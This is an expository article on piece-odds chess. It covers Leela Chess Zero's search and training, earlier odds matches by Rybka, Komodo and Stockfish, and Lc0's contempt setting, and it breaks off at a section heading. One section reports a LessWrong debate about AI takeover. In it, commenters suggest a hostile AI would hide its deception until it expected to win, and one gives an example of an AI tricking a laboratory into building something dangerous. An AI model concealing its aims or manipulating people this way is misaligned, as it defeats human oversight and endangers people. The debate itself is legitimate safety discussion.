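# Piece-odds chess and the Leela networks retrained to beat weaker human opponents

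## Piece odds, and what a self-taught chess network learns to aim at

Piece odds are a handicap in chess. The stronger player, called the odds giver, starts the game without a knight, a rook or a queen, while the weaker player, the odds receiver, starts with a full set. If the odds giver also takes Black, the receiver moves first, and players call the handicap "knight and move" or "queen and move".

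Handicaps of this kind were ordinary in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when people often played chess for money and masters needed a way to persuade amateurs to bet. François-André Philidor, a leading French master of the 1700s, gave odds in the large majority of his games. Odds also served as a rating system, in which a "rook player" was someone who needed an extra rook to play a master on even terms. The custom faded once chess clocks made it easy to give time instead, and once masters came to see chess as a search for the best play, which made starting from a lost position seem rather pointless. It survives mainly in games between people and computers, where computers are now so much stronger that an equal start isn't competitive.

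A side that starts a knight down should lose against perfect play, so it can win or draw only if its opponent makes mistakes. That makes piece odds an awkward task for Leela Chess Zero (Lc0, or Leela), an open-source engine whose neural network learned chess by playing against itself, an equally strong opponent.

### Ratings and clocks

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts the score between them:

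$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two players' ratings, and $E_A$ is the number of points per game that player A can expect, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A player rated 100 points above the opponent expects 0.64 per game, 200 points above 0.76, and 400 points above 0.91. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives human ratings as running from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest, though the exact numbers depend on the pool of players. Ratings on Lichess, the free site where the Leela odds bots play, are therefore on a different scale from those of FIDE, the international federation.

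The formula also gives the rating gap that corresponds to a given score. Adding that gap to the opponents' average rating gives a performance rating. At piece odds, this single figure is convenient because it shows how strong the odds giver was without the piece.

Such a figure depends heavily on the time control. At 3'+2", each player gets three minutes plus two seconds per move, a little over four minutes for forty moves. At 90'+30", a normal tournament control, each player gets nearly two hours for forty moves. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares results at the two speeds for the bot that gives a rook. In blitz, mostly at 3'+2", it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top fifty with an average rating of 2714, a 75 per cent score and a performance rating of 2909. In 31 games at 90'+30" in Jerusalem, it scored 71 per cent against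 opponents who averaged 2166, a performance rating of 2321. The project interprets the difference as a drop of about 600 Elo in the quality of human play when people have to hurry. That number is rough, because the two groups of opponents were far apart in strength and the Jerusalem sample is small, but the difference is large enough that a result at piece odds means little without its time control.

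### What the network puts out

Lc0 is a volunteer re-creation of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero started from random play and learned chess with no knowledge of the game beyond the rules. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, examined 70 million. AlphaZero could search far fewer positions because its neural network picked out promising moves and estimated how good the resulting positions were.

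The network has two main outputs, a policy and an evaluation. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* describes the policy as a probability for every legal move, before any search. AlphaZero's evaluation was a single number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Since July 2019, Lc0 networks have instead given three probabilities that add up to one, for a win, a draw and a loss (WDL for short).

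The project gave its reason in Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, a post of April 2020. A single number has to count a draw as half a win, so a dead draw and a wild position with even chances look the same. The search still wants one number, which it gets from

$$Q = W - L$$

The sample evaluation in that post, 39.5 per cent win, 32.4 per cent draw and 28.1 per cent loss, gives Q = 0.114. On the more familiar scale from 0 to 1, this is an expected score of 0.557, since W + D/2 equals (Q + 1)/2.

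Reducing the win, draw and loss probabilities to Q discards detail that matters more than usual to a side that is a piece down. A position with a 10 per cent chance of winning and a 90 per cent chance of losing has Q = −0.80, and so does one with a 20 per cent chance of drawing and an 80 per cent chance of losing. A search that uses only Q scores them equally, but a player hoping for human errors might strongly prefer one. For this reason, the contempt setting that Lc0 gained in 2023 uses the three separate probabilities.

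### How the search picks a move

Lc0 builds a tree of positions with the current one at the root, adding to it one visit at a time. On each visit, the search walks down from the root, choosing a move at every position, until it reaches one the network has not yet evaluated. It runs the network on that position to get a policy and a WDL estimate. Then it carries the new value back up the path and updates the averages along the way, reversing the sign at each step because what is good for one side is bad for the other. Once the visits run out, the engine plays the root move with the most visits. People usually measure the amount of search in nodes, meaning positions visited per move.

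The rule for choosing a move on the way down is PUCT (predictive upper confidence bounds applied to trees). At every position the search follows the move with the highest value of Q + U, where

$$U = c_{puct} \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{total}}}{1 + N}$$

- Q is the average value of everything the search has so far seen below that move.
- P is the probability that the policy gives the move.
- N is the number of visits the move has had, and $N_{total}$ the number its parent position has had.
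- $c_{puct}$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Q is higher for moves that have turned out well, and U is higher for moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely visited. In an invented example, a position has 100 visits and $c_{puct}$ = 3, the default value in Leela Chess Zero's *Unsorted docs from GitHub wiki*. The favourite move has a policy of 0.60, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10. Its U is 3 × 0.60 × 10 / 81 = 0.22, for a total of 0.32. A less likely move has a policy of 0.05, two visits and an average value of −0.05. Its U is 0.50 and its total is 0.45, so it gets the next visit. A third move, with a policy of 0.001 and no visits, has a U of only 0.03. Lc0 assigns unvisited moves a starting Q somewhat below the position's average, so this move's total is far below the favourite's 0.32 and the search will not visit it for a long time.

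The policy therefore largely determines which moves the engine searches. At a few hundred or a few thousand nodes, the engine may never search a move with a policy value near zero, even though that move may be an excellent try against a person.

Leela uses the same rule and the same network to choose the opponent's replies inside the search tree, so it plans against an opponent as good at finding refutations as it is. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes this approach as modelling the opponent with the agent's own policy and the roles reversed.

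### What self-play training stores

The network begins with random weights and improves by playing itself. For every position in a game the engine runs a search and records how the visits fell among the legal moves. It then picks a move at random in proportion to

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

where τ, the temperature, controls how often a less-visited move gets its turn. AlphaZero also added noise to the policy at the root, so that the games would not all be alike. When the game ends, training has two targets. Silver and colleagues adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce

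$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the game's result z and the network's predicted value v. The second shrinks as the network's policy p approaches the search's visit shares π. The third keeps the weights from growing too large. Lc0 replaces v with the three WDL probabilities. Training requires many games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, with 800 simulations per move. Lc0 relies on volunteers, who run a client on their own machines and send the games to a central server.

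Each half of the training determines what one of the outputs means. The evaluation forecasts the result of a game between two copies of the same engine. If the network gives a side without a knight a 95 per cent chance of losing, that forecast is for a game in which both players are superhuman, apart from the randomness that temperature adds to their moves. Nothing in the training data could have taught the network to forecast a game against a club player with three minutes on the clock.

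The policy is trained to reproduce the results of earlier searches. Monroe and colleagues describe a loop in which adding search to the network produces a stronger teacher, and training distils the teacher's play back into the network. An Lc0 training run from early 2024 that they drew on used 600 nodes per move, so the policy learned to predict, without searching, what a 600-node search would conclude about each position. All of these searches looked for the best result against an equal opponent. A move that lost to a reply only a strong engine would find got few visits, so the next network gave it a lower policy probability, and the next search visited it even less.

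A known weakness of self-play training is that the agent gets good specifically against its current self, which the *Reinforcement Learning* survey calls overfitting. Lc0's documentation gives a milder warning of the same kind, that matches between successive networks tend to show bigger Elo gains than matches against other engines.

### Averages, and why "minimax-trained" is a loose label

Minimax play means choosing the move that is best if the opponent always answers with the best reply. It is tempting to say that Leela's network is minimax-trained, and as shorthand the label does little harm. Strictly it is wrong. Conventional engines such as Stockfish compute a minimax value: the worth of a move is its worth after the single strongest answer. AlphaZero, as Silver and colleagues point out, averages the evaluations in the whole subtree below a move, weak answers included. (There are networks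 that do learn from a real minimax search. *Minimax Strikes Back* (2020) describes a family of them that does without a policy.)

With more nodes, the average moves towards the minimax value. If a move keeps a fixed share of the visits, its N grows in proportion to $N_{total}$ and its U shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N_{total}}$. As the policy's influence fades, Q increasingly determines which moves are searched, and at the opponent's turns nearly all the visits go to the strongest reply. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) formalised this by showing that AlphaZero's visit shares track the mix of moves that maximises expected value minus a penalty for straying from the policy. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) notes that the visit shares and this mix agree as the number of simulations goes to infinity, but can differ noticeably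 when the number is small.

As one would then expect, more search can make Leela worse at piece odds. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, had Lc0 give queen odds to one fixed opponent. With the standard search, it won 23 per cent of the games at 100 nodes per move, 35 per cent at 800 and 25 per cent at 20,000. Joshi's explanation is that deeper search makes the engine play more like the strongest engines in ordinary chess, which are poor at giving odds. Results against a single opponent are weak evidence for exactly where the peak lies, but the win rate fell by ten percentage points after it, whereas in ordinary chess more nodes make an engine stronger.

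### Best response

The alternative to minimax play is a best response, the move that does best against a particular opponent, mistakes included. Write V(s) for the odds giver's expected score in position s. On its own turn the odds giver picks the move with the highest V under either approach. The approaches part on the opponent's turn:

$$V_{minimax}(s) = \min_r V(s_r) \qquad\qquad V_{response}(s) = \sum_r p(r \mid s)\, V(s_r)$$

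Here $s_r$ is the position after reply r, and p(r | s) is the probability that this opponent plays r. Computing a best response requires p, while minimax requires no knowledge of the opponent.

Cohen, in *How To Use AI To Get Better At Chess*, also starts from the idea that both players have some probability of playing each move, so any position has a practical winning chance if it is imagined played out many times. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on Lichess, explains the trade-off with rock-paper-scissors. Throwing each sign a third of the time guarantees an even result against anybody, but only an even result against somebody who always throws rock. Throwing paper beats that person every time, but loses every time to somebody who has caught on.

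In a chess version with invented numbers, the odds giver is a knight down and has two candidate moves. Scores are expected points between 0 and 1.

| | Against a perfect opponent | Against this human |
|---|---|---|
| Move A, which trades queens | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Move B, which sets a trap | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Move B has a refutation. The odds giver scores 0.01 if the opponent finds it and 0.70 otherwise. A perfect opponent always finds it, so minimax play chooses move A, which scores 0.05 against such an opponent. This human finds the refutation 40 per cent of the time, so B is worth 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.424 and is the best response by a wide margin.

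B's advantage over A depends on the assumed 40 per cent chance that the human finds the refutation. If that probability is q, B is worth 0.70 − 0.69q, which falls to A's 0.15 at q = 0.80. A somewhat better player would also use the extra knight better after the queen trade, so the break-even point is higher, up to 0.94 when A is worth only 0.05. In this example, a best response can therefore come out ahead even when its estimate of the opponent is badly wrong. There would be less room for error if B were worth less than 0.70 when the human misses the refutation.

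Move A is deliberately a queen trade, because strong engines tend to permit trades and a side behind in material should usually avoid them. A contributor to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a July 2025 TalkChess thread about grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's games against the bots, argues that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, even against other engines. Leela's odds bots go further, and the Lichess post shows one retreating a knight to a plainly worse square to avoid an exchange.

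If PUCT searched these two moves, its average for B would again be 0.70 − 0.69q, where q is now the share of visits below B that go to the refutation. B looks better than A until q passes 0.94. A short search whose visits are still spread over several replies will therefore choose the trap, and a long one will choose the queen trade. When 40 per cent of the visits have gone to the refutation, the average equals B's true worth against this human. Search-contempt, Joshi's change to the search, deliberately uses this effect.

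This works only if the search initially spreads its visits across the opponent's replies. After millions of games of self-play, the policy may give the refutation 95 per cent from the first visit, and then B won't look good at any node count. The policy may also give B itself very little probability, for the reasons already given. The aim of the original training thus affects both the replies the search predicts and the moves it considers.

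### Networks that predict human moves

A best response needs the probabilities p(r | s), and the most direct source is a network trained on human games to predict what people of a given strength will play. The Leela odds project's training games for knight odds used an opponent engine that emulates strong human play, according to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). The best-known family of human-like networks is Maia, from the University of Toronto group around Ashton Anderson. The first Maia (2020) was a set of networks with AlphaZero's architecture and no search, one for each rating band. Maia-2 (2024) combined all the levels in one network that takes the players' ratings as an input. The first choice of Maia-3, by Monroe and colleagues, matched the move the person actually played in 57.1 per cent of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games. On the same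 positions, Maia-2 scored 52.0 per cent, and Allie, which uses search and has more than four times as many parameters as Maia-3, scored 55.9. These figures are high, because a position has about thirty legal moves on average. More recent work, such as the Maia4All model that *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reviews, tries to imitate individual players.

The predictions are weakest at the level of play that matters most for piece odds against grandmasters. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) gave Maia-3's candidate moves to Stockfish and trained a small model to correct their probabilities using the engine's scores. Between 2500 and 2800 on Lichess, the correction improved the predictions by less than 1 per cent. For blitz games by people above 3000, it raised first-choice accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent, with the largest gain in positions where Maia-3's favourite move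 had a tactical refutation and the human avoided it. A model without search therefore overestimates how often elite players fall for tactics, so its q in the example above would be too low.

It is also uncertain how well the predictions carry over to a board with a queen missing, since few human games reach such a position in the opening. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) examined the related question of whether Maia still plays like a person when it shares a game with another engine and reaches unfamiliar positions. Maia still favored captures and checks, as humans do, but did not show the expected reluctance to move pieces backwards. The forum contributor reports that, in his own testing, giving odds to a 2500-rated human was much the same as giving them to a bot of equal strength in ordinary chess. That is a practitioner's impression, and the odds-giving bots' results against people are the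 better test.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) bears on how much of a network must be retrained to change its aim. It studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, including threats to pieces, from the network's internal state about equally well at every rating setting. Retraining only the final layer, which holds 8.2 per cent of the parameters, raised best-move accuracy at the lowest setting from 14 to 83 per cent. The study used only positions that the network could already solve at its highest setting, which favours a good result, and the retraining moved Maia-2 from human-like towards strong play, whereas an odds giver needs Leela to move the other way. Still, Maia-2 could represent a threat without acting on it, and a small amount of training was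 enough to change how it played.

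## Stockfish, Rybka and Komodo giving odds before the Leela bots

Programmers started giving grandmasters odds once games on equal terms had become one-sided. In *The Year 2007 in Review*, Weeks dates the end of equal matches to November 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Larry Kaufman organised many of the handicap matches over the next fifteen years. He joined the team behind the engine Rybka in 2007, became a grandmaster soon afterwards, and later helped write the engine Komodo. Neither engine had a policy network like Leela's, and both normally chose moves by minimax search.

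### Rybka gives a pawn

In March 2007, Vasik Rajlich's engine Rybka played eight games against grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, giving him odds of a different pawn each time. It won four, drew three and lost one. In August it played grandmaster Joel Benjamin on similar terms, except that it took Black in half the games. Chess Daily News' *man and pawn odd versus rybka* gives the time control as 60'+30", which Benjamin chose. Rybka won two games, drew five and lost one.

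The two met again in January 2008, at 90'+30". This time Rybka kept all its pieces but played Black in every game, and each draw counted as a win for Benjamin. Rybka won the match 6–2, with six wins and two draws. Kaufman (2022), in *Rybka vs GM Joel Benjamin 2008 Draw Odds Match*, estimated its performance rating at about 2970. Under ordinary scoring it had seven points out of eight, which adds 338 to Benjamin's rating of roughly 2600, and Kaufman added another 35 because Rybka played Black throughout.

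With handicaps this small, an engine can rely on ordinary good play. A side that is a pawn down often still has a defensible position, and the best move against perfect play is usually a decent try against a person too. Kaufman's goal at Rybka was one step harder, the old handicap of "pawn and move", in which the engine plays Black without its f7 pawn. In *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match*, Kaufman called it a substantial handicap, but not one that lets a strong player win just by trading pieces, as an extra knight does. In March 2008 Rybka played a variant of this handicap against the grandmaster Roman Dzindzichashvili, taking Black with a different pawn missing in each game, and drew 4–4. In June it gave a knight to John Meyer, a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster, and lost all four games.

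### Komodo gives a knight

Komodo's early handicaps were also smaller than a whole piece. *Komodo Defies Odds vs Mikhalevski* describes six games at 45'+15" against the grandmaster Victor Mikhalevski, in which Komodo gave a pawn and two moves, a rook for a knight, or two pawns. In the spring of 2020 it gave a full knight to the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon in six games at 15'+10". According to *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, this was the first formal match on record in which a grandmaster took knight odds in rapid chess. Komodo played White in every game, alternately without its b1 knight and its g1 knight. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon recalls that he blundered the extra piece back in the opening of the first game and Komodo crushed him from level material. He won the other five games.

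Kaufman explained in *Komodo vs. GM Lenderman match; "Almost a knight"* that a full knight had proved too much even against a somewhat lower-rated grandmaster, so he added compensations for the missing knight when Komodo played its next opponent, Alex Lenderman.

Komodo Dragon, the next version, added a small neural network to judge positions. It gave Hikaru Nakamura two pawns in rapid games and beat him 6½–1½. Kaufman then returned to knight odds for three matches in which the grandmaster had a rapid clock and Dragon used only part of its time.

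| Opponent | Date | Dragon's pace | Score (Dragon first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Wirig | July 2021 | about half its time at 15'+10" | 3–6 |
| Eugene Perelshteyn | November 2021 | 3'+2" against 15'+10" | 2–4 |
| Ben Finegold | January 2022 | blitz against rapid | 2–4 |

The Finegold score is an inference. Leela Chess Zero's post announcing its retrained odds network gives Dragon's combined record at knight odds and 15'+10" as three wins, eight draws and ten losses in three unnamed matches. The three matches covered here had nine, six and six games, also 21 in total, and subtracting the first two results leaves two points out of six for the Finegold match. Seven points out of 21 corresponds to playing about 120 rating points below the opposition, or a performance of about 2380 against grandmasters near 2500. Kaufman, in *GM Lenderman vs Dragon, two pawns and move Rapid*, put Dragon in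 the low 2400s.

Dragon officially won the Wirig match 5–4, because the players had agreed to count draws as wins for the engine. It did better without its g1 knight, scoring 2½ out of 5, than without its b1 knight, scoring half a point out of 4. Kaufman explained the difference to Picado (2021), in *Komodo Dragon vs GM Wirig knight odds match*. He said White's best practical try is to open the game with the king's pawn, but Black can reply with the queen's pawn, and after the exchange Black's queen stands in the centre. A knight on b1 can attack the queen at once and gain time. Without that knight, White is simply a piece down, and the other first moves do not "set enough problems". The Komodo team was thus already choosing openings by how hard they were for a person, though it did so by hand.

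The handicap on Dragon's clock was deliberate. In *Komodo Dragon vs. GM Perelshteyn, knight odds match*, Kaufman (2021) reported simulations in which Dragon, when a knight down, gained nothing from more thinking time than a blitz game allows. Faster replies also leave the human less time to think while the engine's clock runs. Uri Blass, a regular on the same forum who organised a knight-odds event in Jerusalem before the Leela tournament there, objected that precision starts to help once the engine has won back some material, so it should save its time for that stage. Both could be right, since Kaufman was describing the average over a game. Kaufman also notes that Perelshteyn, who had trained with a copy of Dragon, won by the same proportion as Wirig.

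The result of the Finegold match convinced Kaufman that he should have used Dragon's second mode, which uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the family of methods that includes Leela's search. Kaufman (2022), in *Komodo Dragon vs GM Ben Finegold knight odds match*, wrote that this mode played better against people at rapid speed. He had not used it because he doubted that it would also be better at blitz speed, and because it did worse against simulated humans.

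### How strong an opponent could they beat?

Two accounts of the period look incompatible. In March 2025 Kaufman wrote on the Leela project's Discord server that about a decade earlier Komodo, then the best engine, had been pretty even with typical grandmasters in knight-odds blitz at 3'+2". Joshi claims in a paper on search-contempt that before 2023 engines could not consistently beat players above FIDE 2000 at odds.

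At knight odds in fast games, an engine that breaks even with typical grandmasters, who are rated about 2500, should score about 95 per cent against someone rated 2000, according to the Elo formula. Even at rapid speed, Dragon's performance in the low 2400s implies a score above 90 per cent against the same player. The formula is less reliable over so wide a rating gap, but here it probably underestimates the engine, because weaker players get less out of the extra piece. titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* quotes Kaufman's rule of thumb that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is around international-master level, and about 600 between himself at 2400 and his students at 1800.

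The conflict disappears in slower games or at larger handicaps. In the same message Kaufman said that in classical games engines of that period could barely give knight odds to players around FIDE 2100. Such an engine's expected score against a 2000-rated player would be only about 64 per cent. He recalled that some people had imagined an engine one day breaking even at rook odds, but that a suggestion of queen odds would have been taken as a joke. Joshi's paper is mainly about queen odds, and the claim is sound for those. But it is too sweeping if applied to all odds, and Rybka's results at pawn odds against grandmasters also contradict it.

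### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, quoted Kaufman while writing up an experiment of 2023 on how much extra material an ordinary player needs to beat the best engine. The player was titotal, with a Lichess rating of 1200 in blitz and 1600 in rapid, which an online calculator converted to about 1100 FIDE. The opponent was Stockfish 14 at the top level offered on Lichess, with a search depth of 22 moves and one second per move. On the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, each side starts with 39 points.

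| Stockfish plays without | Extra material | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | 9 wins and 1 loss in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 18% | loss, win, loss, win |
| Rook | 14% | about 20 losses, then a draw, then some 30 more games before the first win |
| Knight | 8% | lost every one of a few games |

titotal won the first three games at queen odds in a row, and the one loss came from a blundered queen. Stockfish lost just as easily at that handicap when titotal gave it a deeper search and more time.

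titotal's method was to play safe and to trade pieces at every chance. Playing safe meant leaving no piece unprotected, checking for forks and pins, and trying nothing clever. At queen odds the material count starts at 39 to 30, but once both sides have exchanged all their knights and bishops it is 27 to 18, so a 30 per cent advantage has grown to 50 per cent. Each exchange also leaves Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps. titotal still lost pawns and sometimes a whole piece to tactics, but Stockfish never had enough left to make up the difference before the remaining pieces were traded off.

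Titotal found rook odds far harder than two-bishop odds, although the two differ by only one point by the usual point values. A rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game, so titotal was effectively playing Stockfish with equal material throughout the opening, and most of the lead had gone by the time the extra rook came into play. The one win came after a lucky opening that allowed most of the pieces to be traded.

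titotal converted these results into the rating a player would need to score as well against a full-strength Stockfish, which the post rates at 3549. The answers were about 3900 for the queen, 3549 for the two bishops and 2750 for the rook. The samples are tiny and the Elo formula is crude at such distances, so the conversion gives only an order of magnitude. It does bring out how fast the balance shifts. Between rook odds and queen odds, an amateur went from almost never winning to almost always winning.

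titotal had also played queen odds as a child, against a father who competed in local tournaments, and often lost. The post's explanation is that a player needs a certain amount of skill to make use of extra material. Another explanation is that the father was playing to beat a child, and Stockfish was not playing to beat an amateur. titotal came close to this when writing about rook odds, remarking that a grandmaster might do better than the engine there by deliberately picking positions that the opponent would find difficult.

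### The argument about superhuman AI

The experiment addressed a claim about conflict between people and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared such a conflict to an amateur's game against a grandmaster. He thought it was pointless to work through the details because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

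titotal answered that the same reasoning would show that Stockfish must beat an amateur at queen odds, which it did not. So the reasoning proves too much. There will always be some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome, and what matters is where it lies. If people discovered a hostile AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and servers, it might be on the wrong side of that line. titotal added that a less intelligent AI under human control might, for the same reason, defeat a more intelligent one that had escaped it.

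In the post, titotal did not claim to know what a queen would correspond to in a real conflict, but thought it would have to be far more than 30 per cent more people, since generals have won battles while badly outnumbered. The real world also has secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side.

On LessWrong, a forum where the post also appeared, many readers rejected the comparison. Some argued that intelligence matters more in larger games. Anyone can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, while the physical world offers vastly more possible actions than chess. One reader replied that the world is also so unpredictable that extra intelligence may bring little advantage in a single contest, as with forecasting the weather a year ahead. Others attacked the premise that people would catch the AI early. They argued that detecting deception is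 itself a contest of intelligence, and that an AI that expected to lose an open fight would hide until it expected to win. Chess has no equivalent of this, because both players see the whole board and the game starts at once.

Those objections don't change the chess result, but other readers questioned whether Stockfish fairly measures what intelligence can do with fewer pieces. One pointed to human players who do better. Nakamura once deliberately gave away his queen early in every game of a long online series and still reached a 2500 rating on Chess.com. The conditions were easier than titotal's queen odds, because his opponents had little time and giving up a queen in the opening usually wins something in return. Even so, a 2500-rated Chess.com player is far stronger than titotal, and Nakamura is far weaker than Stockfish at ordinary chess.

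The Leela odds bots settled that dispute. In *All of simplegeometry's Comments + Replies*, simplegeometry wrote that the experiment's result held only for "Nash solvers", engines that look for play no opponent could exploit and so give up most of their attacking chances when they are losing. LeelaQueenOdds, whose training used a model of strong human players, performed at a Lichess rating of 2000 to 2900 depending on the time control, far above titotal's rating. Gwern's *‘AI chess’ directory* includes a comment, credited to Järviniemi and dated 2025, by a player rated around 2100 in fast Lichess games. Järviniemi beat Stockfish at rook odds on the first attempt, but needed more than 50 games to win once against LeelaQueenOdds with one minute each and a one-second increment. With three minutes each and a two-second increment, the games were competitive. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which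 simplegeometry's comment prompted, describes losing to such a bot as feeling like playing while tired, with one blunder after another.

LessWrong reviews each year's posts after a delay. In the review of 2023 posts, one reader voted against titotal's post, saying that LeelaQueenOdds had severely undermined its main result. Another agreed that the post was wrong but liked it because commenters had predicted that such a bot was possible.

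titotal's logical point survives. Some handicap is still too large for any engine, and a person who had played about fifteen ordinary games in their life reported beating a Leela bot that had started without its bishops and knights, at the ninth or tenth attempt. In a later exchange about LeelaQueenOdds, one commenter made the same point by offering to beat a god at odds of queen and knight. The reply was that everybody accepts that such handicaps exist, and that this is of little use because people have poor intuitions about how large they must be. The experiment seemed to offer a measurement in place of an intuition. But what it measured was the handicap at which one particular engine loses, and that engine was not trying to exploit its opponent. When the Leela project changed what its engine was trying to do, the skill a person needed to win at queen odds rose by something like a thousand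 rating points. Part of that comes from the faster clocks, but it is still a very large correction, and it goes against the side of the argument that titotal was defending.

### Wrong aim or unfamiliar positions

Readers had offered two explanations for Stockfish's weakness well before the Leela results. Gwern, an essayist on AI and other subjects, suggested that the positions were unlike those it was tuned for. Stockfish's developers test and tune it on ordinary chess, which never produces a full board with one queen missing, so there is no reason to expect it to judge such a position well. A commenter called lc thought the problem was worse. Stockfish cannot represent its opponent's weaknesses, so it plays against a 1200-rated amateur exactly as it would against another Stockfish. lc compared it to an AI that abandons a plan to trick a laboratory into building something dangerous because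 it assumes the staff are as clever as it is. On this view the engine has the wrong aim, as in the previous section's example of the trap and the queen trade.

Both explanations predict that an engine will do badly at odds, and they differ over what would help.

- If the aim is wrong, an engine that expects human mistakes should improve at once, even with the same knowledge of chess. Thinking longer under the old aim should help little and may hurt. The weakness should grow with the size of the handicap and the gap in skill, because that is where the best move against perfect play and the best try against a person are furthest apart.
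- If the positions are unfamiliar, the engine should misjudge them even by the standard of perfect play. Games from odds positions against equally strong opponents should cure much of the weakness, and a longer search should cure some of it, because the search can correct a poor first judgement. The weakness should depend on how strange the position looks, so a small but odd-looking handicap could cause more trouble than a large one.

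The conventional engines' results tend to suggest that they were held back at piece odds by the wrong aim more than by too little search. Kaufman's simulations found no benefit from extra time at knight odds, and titotal won just as easily against a deeper Stockfish. When Joshi later tested standard Leela at queen odds, its results got worse once the search went beyond a moderate length. The pawn-odds results also fit, since Rybka needed no special preparation to beat grandmasters there. Kaufman also remarked that Dragon did better against people in its MCTS mode, which averages over replies and so gives some weight to an opponent's mistakes. This supports the same explanation, though only weakly.

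In a test Kaufman described in 2022, Dragon and Stockfish each gave a knight to an old version of Rybka in 1,000 games at 2'+1". Dragon, using what Kaufman called a "special net", scored 37 per cent and Stockfish 29.25 per cent, a difference of about 60 rating points. Kaufman did not explain how the special net differed, but if it was trained on games with a knight missing, the gain would show the value of familiarity with such positions. He was amazed that any engine could give Rybka a knight and not lose too badly. He estimated that this Rybka would rate 2800 or more against human grandmasters, yet Dragon scored slightly better against it than against grandmasters rated near 2500. Dragon's way of choosing moves may have suited opponents that err as engines do, but the grandmasters also had several times as long to think, which alone might explain the difference.

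The Leela bots that beat grandmasters do not settle the question either, because their training introduced both games that began with pieces missing and a human-like opponent to beat. The Leela volunteers' earlier attempt, in 2023, comes closer to a clean test. It kept the same network, with no training on missing pieces, and changed how the search valued each position when the opponent was weaker.

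## The win-draw-loss contempt setting of 2023

Contempt is a setting that makes a chess engine play as if its opponent were weaker than itself. Chess programs had offered it for years, and in 2023 Leela's developers rebuilt it around the network's estimated chances of winning, drawing and losing.

### A penalty on draws

An engine normally scores a draw as zero, so if it evaluates its position as slightly worse than equal, it will repeat moves to reach a draw, even against an opponent it would probably beat. Chess Programming Wiki's *Contempt Factor* describes the usual remedy, a draw score that reflects the expected difference in strength between the program and its opponent. The simplest version is in Mediocre Chess' *Contempt factor*, where a repeated position returns −50 instead of 0, so the engine takes the draw only if it evaluates itself as more than half a pawn behind.

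Don's forum post about Komodo, *The importance of contempt*, gives an example of what goes wrong without a penalty for draws. At a tournament in Leiden, Komodo nearly accepted a draw against a much weaker program because its draw score was fixed at zero, and its operators could not intervene. Stockfish gained the same feature in October 2012. The programmer Marco Costalba, whose commit note NCM reproduces, called it "very crude and very basic". It changed only the scores of draws by repetition and under the fifty-move rule.

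A penalty of this kind takes effect only when the search reaches an actual draw, so a dull position that will end in a draw forty moves later keeps its old score. Some programmers therefore added other rules. *Dragon by Komodo Chess* (cc2150dx, 2020) quotes the readme of Komodo Dragon, in which a positive contempt also discourages piece trades and blocked pawn structures. The recommended setting in the readme is 0 against opponents of nearly equal strength.

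Leela's network estimates the chance of a draw in every position, so its developers could apply a penalty long before a draw appeared on the board. They made the draw score adjustable in v0.24, in March 2020. According to Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v024 has been released* (2020), the option "may work as contempt", or switch the engine to Armageddon, a format in which a draw counts as a win for Black. With a draw score of c, the search uses

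$$Q = W - L + cD$$

where D is the probability of a draw. At c = 0 this is the ordinary Q. At c = −1 it becomes 2W − 1, which treats a draw as a loss.

Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, a 2023 post by the developer Naphthalin, reports that the option had little effect on which openings Lc0 chose. This is probably because nearly all sensible openings are drawish between equal engines, so a penalty on draws lowers their scores by similar amounts. If c is −0.2, for example, and one opening leads to a draw 60 per cent of the time and another 55 per cent, the penalty lowers Q by 0.12 for the first and 0.11 for the second. Armageddon scoring did change the engine's aim, and the project did a training run, T71.5, in which every game was Armageddon. But the results suffered because, between strong modern engines, White has little chance of winning from the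 starting position.

A penalty on draws has another flaw when a side is a piece down, because a draw is then a good result. The odds giver needs better estimates of how often a weaker opponent will let it draw or win, and the draw score does not change those estimates.

### A mean and a spread

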